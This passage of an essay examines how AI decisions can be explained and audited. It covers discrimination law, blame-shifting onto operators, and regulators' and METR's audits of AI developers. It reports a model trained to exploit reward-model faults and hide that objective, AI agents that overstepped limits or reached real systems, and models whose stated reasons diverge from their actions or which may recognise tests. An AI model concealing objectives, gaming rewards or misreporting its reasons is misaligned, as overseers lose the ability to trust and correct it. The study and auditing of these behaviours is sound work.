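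But the applicant may be able to get better evidence than Reeves had, since nobody could rerun the decision of Reeves's manager with a younger employee. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. A real Todd Baker could ask the court to order more runs of that comparison. If the result kept changing with the name, he would have shown that the stated reason was incomplete and what it left out.

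### What intent means when a model did the sorting

Even a perfect test of the model leaves open whether anyone intended to discriminate. The word could mean several things here.

A person may have wanted to sort people by race and used the model to do it. Blame is easiest to assign in this case. The cancelled humanities grants came close to it, since officials chose the question and adopted ChatGPT's answers. The best evidence is what the people involved wrote to each other and to the model.

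Proving intent may take more than showing that the employer knew the model favoured one group and kept using it. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for government jobs, although almost all veterans there were men. The legislature knew this, but the Court said that intent required acting "because of", not merely "in spite of", the effect on women. Feeney was a constitutional case, but courts have applied the same idea to employment claims.

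Or it could mean only that race changed the model's decision. Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), which concerned employees dismissed for being gay or transgender, gives this reading some support. The Court asked whether changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's choice, which is also the test for behavioural faithfulness. But those employers knew the fact they were acting on, whereas a recruiter who follows a model's ranking may not know that race affected it.

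In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), a similar case involving only people, a manager dismissed an army reservist after relying on accusations from supervisors who resented his military duties. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable even if the manager had no such bias herself. A biased model can mislead an honest recruiter in much the same way. But the Court required the supervisors to have intended to get the reservist dismissed, and it is hard to say what would count as such an intention in a model.

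It may be sensible to separate compensation from blame. If a reliable test shows that race changed the outcome, the employer should compensate the applicant, since it chose the model and benefits from it. Calling someone at the company a discriminator should require evidence of what that person knew or wanted. American law already partly allows this, because employment cases still have an effects test like the one the CFPB removed for lending.

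### Whether an offered account is enough

Some researchers think a model's explanation can be judged even if it doesn't describe what produced the decision. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) propose treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", a stand-in for the actor in Bovens's account of accountability, without claiming that it is morally responsible. They argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not inner processes that nobody can observe, so a post-hoc explanation is still useful because it reveals the model's priorities and can lead an auditor back to the training data.

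In one study, researchers trained three fairly small models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, or on versions rewritten to favour self-interest. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one kind, an AI system working in a personnel department finds that an unqualified person got a job through favouritism, and must either process the decision quietly or leak it to the candidate who lost out. The models trained on the rewritten rules shifted from justifying their choices by safety to justifying them by self-interest. Instructions in the prompt could suppress this shift, or produce it in models without the special training.

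This is decent evidence that explanations carry traces of training, which could help an investigator decide whether to look at the developer. It doesn't show that an explanation identifies the cause of a particular act. Nguyen and colleagues report that the models' stated reasons systematically diverged from the actions they selected. An investigator would also need the prompt, or she might blame the developer for something the deployer wrote.

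Their reading of accountability is also too generous to the actor. A forum can look for evidence beyond the actor's account, as the Supreme Court did with the contrived reason for the census question. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys theories of accountability and traces two old senses of "account". One is a steward's ledger, which an auditor checks for accuracy, and the other is a story that has to persuade an assembly. The Replit agent's confession was an account in the second sense, but Lemkin needed a record that could be checked for accuracy.

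Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, hold that an explanation has to give the system's actual reasons. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last, perhaps because of her race or sex. If the system rejects her automatically, there may be nobody to blame. They would often put a person in charge of the decision, such as Herbert, the personnel manager. But blame requires some knowledge of what one is doing. If Herbert can't tell why the system ranked April last, he may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her. He therefore needs the system's reasons, especially when he disagrees with its ranking and has to work out whether the mistake is his or the system's.

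One objection to the argument is that Herbert can be at fault even if the system gives him no explanation. If he knows that nobody has tested it for bias and follows it anyway, he has taken a risk with other people's careers. The argument is more convincing when he has tried to be careful. It also requires the system's reasons to be behaviourally faithful. Suppose the system tells him that April has too little management experience, but changing her race would have changed her rank. Herbert now looks like an informed decision-maker, but he is worse off than if he had received only the ranking, because he has less reason to be suspicious.

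*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever deploys an AI agent should set its limits beforehand and inspect its records afterwards, since the agent may act too often for anyone to approve each step. The deployer must then answer for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This lets us decide who has to respond without knowing the agent's reasons, but it doesn't settle how much to blame her. Lemkin, for example, deployed an agent and set a limit in capital letters, but the platform gave him no way to enforce it.

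### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty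 to endangerment in 2023.

Vasquez did have a job to do, and the evidence against her was real. But "the driver wasn't watching" sounds so complete that an inquiry can end there, before anyone asks why Uber relied on one person to stay alert for hours in a car where she seldom had to intervene. The investigators asked because their task was to prevent future crashes.

A system's explanation can also direct blame at whoever acted last before the harm. Software may report "The user approved this action" when the user clicked a box that appears 200 times a day. Even if the message is true, it describes only the cause closest to the harm. Baum, Mantel and colleagues worry that users will grow careless if only developers answer for bias, but developers may grow just as careless if the last person to click always takes the blame.

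The EU directive guards against this in one respect. If a defective product and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. It can't pay the man with the insulin app less because a nurse should have noticed the dose. It may, however, be able to recover some of the money from others. This protects the patient more than the nurse, who could still lose her job.

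Suppose a radiologist in hospital B signed off every patient whom the model wrongly cleared. The developer says, correctly, that its tool only advises and that she made the final decision. An inquiry could give ten other radiologists the same images and heat maps, and the same 30 seconds per scan. If most of them clear the same patients, she was probably no more careless than her colleagues, and the inquiry should turn to whoever decided that 30 seconds was enough.

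## Auditing a company's system for a regulator

A regulator often has to judge a system before it has harmed anyone, and gets most of its information from the company that built or uses it. That company gains if the regulator is reassured. Unlike an engineer asking a colleague to help find a fault, a bank explaining its lending model would usually prefer that the regulator find nothing wrong.

### Explanations the company chooses

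*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this conflict makes methods such as LIME and SHAP unsuitable for holding companies to account.

1. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging, the people giving and receiving an explanation both want it to be informative. In an adversarial setting, such as a disputed loan refusal, the company does better with an explanation that nobody can contest.
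2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. There are many defensible ways to describe what mattered, and they disagree.
3. The company chooses among them. It picks the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself.
4. An outsider can rule out absurd choices but can't show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another.
5. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an auditor has to run the model on cases of her own. Once she can do that, she can test its decisions directly and ignore the explanation.

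Bordt and colleagues support the second and third steps with experiments on simple public datasets. They applied four explanation methods to one person's result from a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the person's age, while DiCE ranked capital gains first. In German credit data with 20 facts about each applicant, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant. Two diabetes models agreed on 94% of patients, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model made it.

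Companies can also deliberately shape explanations to mislead.

The second step goes too far. All 100 of an applicant's counterfactuals can be true at once. The problem is that the bank chooses which ones she sees, just as it chooses the reasons in a refusal notice. A regulator could limit that choice by fixing the method and the comparison group before the bank builds its model, though the bank would still choose the model.

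Bordt and colleagues also observe that people have more reason to give true explanations when they expect to deal with each other again. A regulator can come back every year and fine the bank for a false answer. As long as she checks its answers, the bank has more to lose by misleading her than by misleading an applicant it will never see again.

### The bait and switch

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) make a related complaint. Lawmakers ask for a model's actual reasons. For example, a 2022 Canadian bill that never became law would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors" behind an automated prediction. But people would often get a plausible account that a second algorithm produces after the first has made its decision. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They are not unique, may not contain the real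 reasons, and come too late to have influenced the decision, so people can't safely plan around them or use them to assign blame.

Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a formula that adds up points. These models are sometimes less accurate, and Babic and Cohen think lawmakers should address that trade-off openly.

Their criticism applies best to feature attributions and less to reruns, which establish facts about the model even though they happen after the decision. A readable model helps an auditor, as the rule about asthma and pneumonia showed. But a ten-line scorecard can include a postcode that acts as a proxy for ethnicity, and the auditor can't tell from reading that line how many people it affects. Bordt and colleagues, who also see advantages in readable models, knew of no research on how well these models work when the company and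 the auditor have opposing interests.

The best reply to both papers is that an explanation can help an auditor choose what to test, since she can't try every combination of factors. In the *Pando* experiments, true explanations helped the investigator and false ones did little harm.

An auditor who follows this advice has to remember that the bank wrote the explanation. If it names income and debts, and she spends her whole budget testing those, she will miss any effect of the postcode. She should keep part of the budget for factors the bank left out. She can also hold the bank to what it wrote. If the bank said that postcodes play no part and her test shows that they do, she learns that the bank either doesn't understand its model or isn't being candid about it.

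Bordt and colleagues are right that an auditor shouldn't accept an explanation as evidence that the model is acceptable, but wrong to call explanations useless once she can query the model.

### Testing the decisions

Suppose an auditor has 4,000 realistic loan applications. She randomly gives 2,000 of them a name common in an ethnic minority and the other 2,000 a name common in the majority. The bank refuses 360 of the first group (18%) and 240 of the second (12%).

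To see whether chance could explain the gap, she compares it with its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would typically vary by luck:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the overall refusal rate, 600 out of 4,000 or 0.15, and n₁ and n₂ are both 2,000. The standard error is about 1.13 percentage points, so the 6-point gap is about 5.3 standard errors. If the name made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a million such tests.

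Because she assigned the names at random, the two groups have about the same incomes, debts and credit histories, so the name must have caused the gap. She has established this without reading any explanation from the bank, and no explanation can refute it. The bank may say that it refused all 600 applications for low income, and income may really have mattered in every one, but some of those applicants would still have got the loan under the other name.

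If the auditor can query the model directly, she can run every application under both names. Suppose the model refuses 280 applications only under the minority name and 40 only under the majority name. The gap is still 6 points, but she now knows that the name decided the result for 320 applications, or 8%. Random assignment is more useful when a loan officer also reads the file, since he might notice the same application arriving twice.

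The test leaves several things open.

- **The cause.** The model may treat the name as a sign of ethnicity, or of age or social class. With only two names, it may even be reacting to something peculiar to one of them, so she should repeat the test with dozens. The bank will need to know more about the cause to repair the fault.
- **Other routes to the same result.** Each application kept its postcode whichever name it got. A model that marks down minority neighbourhoods would do so equally under both names, and this test would miss it completely.
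- **Other groups.** The result says nothing about women, older people or people with disabilities.
- **Small gaps.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gap, she would need about 20,000 applications under each name.
- **Later versions.** The bank may retrain the model next month. It may also have given her a different version from the one it uses, so she should rerun some recent real decisions and check that the results match.

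Comparing refusal rates for real applicants can reveal the postcode effect, but real groups also differ in income and debts. The auditor wants to know whether people who would have repaid got refused more often in one group. The bank can't tell her, because the people it refused never had a loan to repay.

### When an auditor needs to see inside

How far an auditor can get depends on what the company lets her see.

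| What she has | What she can check |
|---|---|
| The company's own report | Whether its argument is complete and consistent |
| The ability to submit cases | How the output changes with anything she thinks of varying |
| Logs and outcomes of real decisions | Whether the live system matches the one she tested, and whom it affected |
| The model's weights and internal activity | Whether the model represents something she suspects, and what else might be worth testing |
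| Training data and code | What the model learned from, including material nobody mentioned |
| Staff and internal messages | What the company knew and what it left out of its report |

The second and third rows are enough to answer a question like the one about names. She needs access to the system's internals when she doesn't know what to vary in the inputs. For example, if a fault appears in one input per million, 3,000 random tests have about a 0.3% chance of finding it.

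She may also need them if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, which a lending scorecard won't do but a language model might. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its safety argument, the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic staged an audit of a language model they had trained to have a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training. They gave the language model invented documents describing 52 supposed faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to exploit these faults, including some it had encountered only in the documents. The researchers then trained it not to reveal the objective, so asking it to explain its behavior was unlikely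 to help.

Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all discovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious concepts in its activity, provoked odd behaviour in conversation, and searched the training data, which contained the invented documents. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not discover the objective.

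This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show which kind of access helped most, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. The planted documents also described the faults openly, and a company's real training data may contain nothing so revealing. The fourth team's failure doesn't prove that the task was impossible without that access. In follow-up work, researchers who knew the objective got the model to reveal it by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where the training to conceal it worked less well.

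### Audits of AI developers in 2026

Outside evaluators have since begun to examine companies rather than single models. From February to March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot assessment of how likely the AI agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were to start operating outside the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies withheld further information important to its conclusions. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said its deeper access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It also argued for assessing companies periodically, because the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release misses what happens inside the company beforehand.

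Preparing for an audit can expose gaps in what a company knows. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of the models' work for such cases. In August, while assembling records for METR, it found a set the search had missed, containing a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

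Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much more reassuring than the first search, but a Claude model was checking the conduct of other Claude models. An outside auditor would therefore want to read a random sample of the records herself, including some that the first pass had discarded.

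### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's August 2026 report contains one about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company argues, among other things, that its models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it had. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in the 186-page report.

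METR published its assessment of that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But METR based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

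An appeals court can uphold a trial judge's result for a different reason. A regulator can't simply do the same with a finding that a model's risk is low, because the reason determines how long the finding will hold. Good safeguards might keep the next model's risk low too, but limited capability no longer limits the risk once a more capable model arrives.

The doubt about the methods is just as serious. If Anthropic would have reported a low risk regardless of the true risk, its report is hardly evidence of low risk, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

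METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. From these examples, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version, however carefully, would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they were still checking the company's account of the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. An unused veto is still a problem because the public can't know how many reviews a company has stopped.

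Anthropic has since allowed deeper access. In October it began giving six METR staff almost the same use of its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). The first results concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic let METR disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

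That assessment also identified a statement that was defensible but misleading. Anthropic's public report had put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for this kind of acceleration and, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it was plausible that the company had already crossed it. METR still agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe.

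Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" companies' safety claims. Companies don't state these claims in a standard form that an outsider could prove false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. A lending claim such as "the name makes no difference to refusals" is precise enough for one auditor to refute in an afternoon, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether "severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed."

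### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act asks companies mostly for records and tests. The provider of a high-risk system, such as a credit-scoring model, must:

- write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, covering its design, its data and its test results, and keep it for ten years;
- build the system so that it logs events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
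- test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand;
- examine the training data for likely biases.

The company using the system must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months. For credit scoring, these duties start in December 2027 because of the postponement described earlier.

The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. But its supervisory authority can demand the documentation and the training and testing datasets. The authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has found the documents and its own tests insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for the system to be tested if the documentation isn't enough to determine whether the law has been broken. This order makes sense because an auditor can usually answer questions about outcomes by testing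 and only sometimes has to look at the code.

The Act requires logging but doesn't list what a credit-scoring log must contain, so a bank might record that it refused an application at 10:42 but not the inputs or the version of the model. An auditor couldn't rerun that decision. A regulator should ask in advance for both to be logged, because nobody can recover them later.

American banks work under guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losing money or breaking the law because a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026 the main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with a more flexible version, aimed mainly at larger banks. It keeps the central principle of "effective challenge", meaning that a model should be examined by competent people who didn't build it and have enough influence to get it changed. They should check whether its design makes sense, compare its predictions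 with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. Banks are expected to do the same for models they buy from suppliers.

Those examiners normally work for the bank. They have less reason to defend the model than its developers do, but they share the bank's interest in an uneventful inspection, so a government examiner should repeat a few of their tests and not just read their report. The guidance isn't binding law, and it leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's conventional scoring model but not the language model that summarises an applicant's file for the loan officer.
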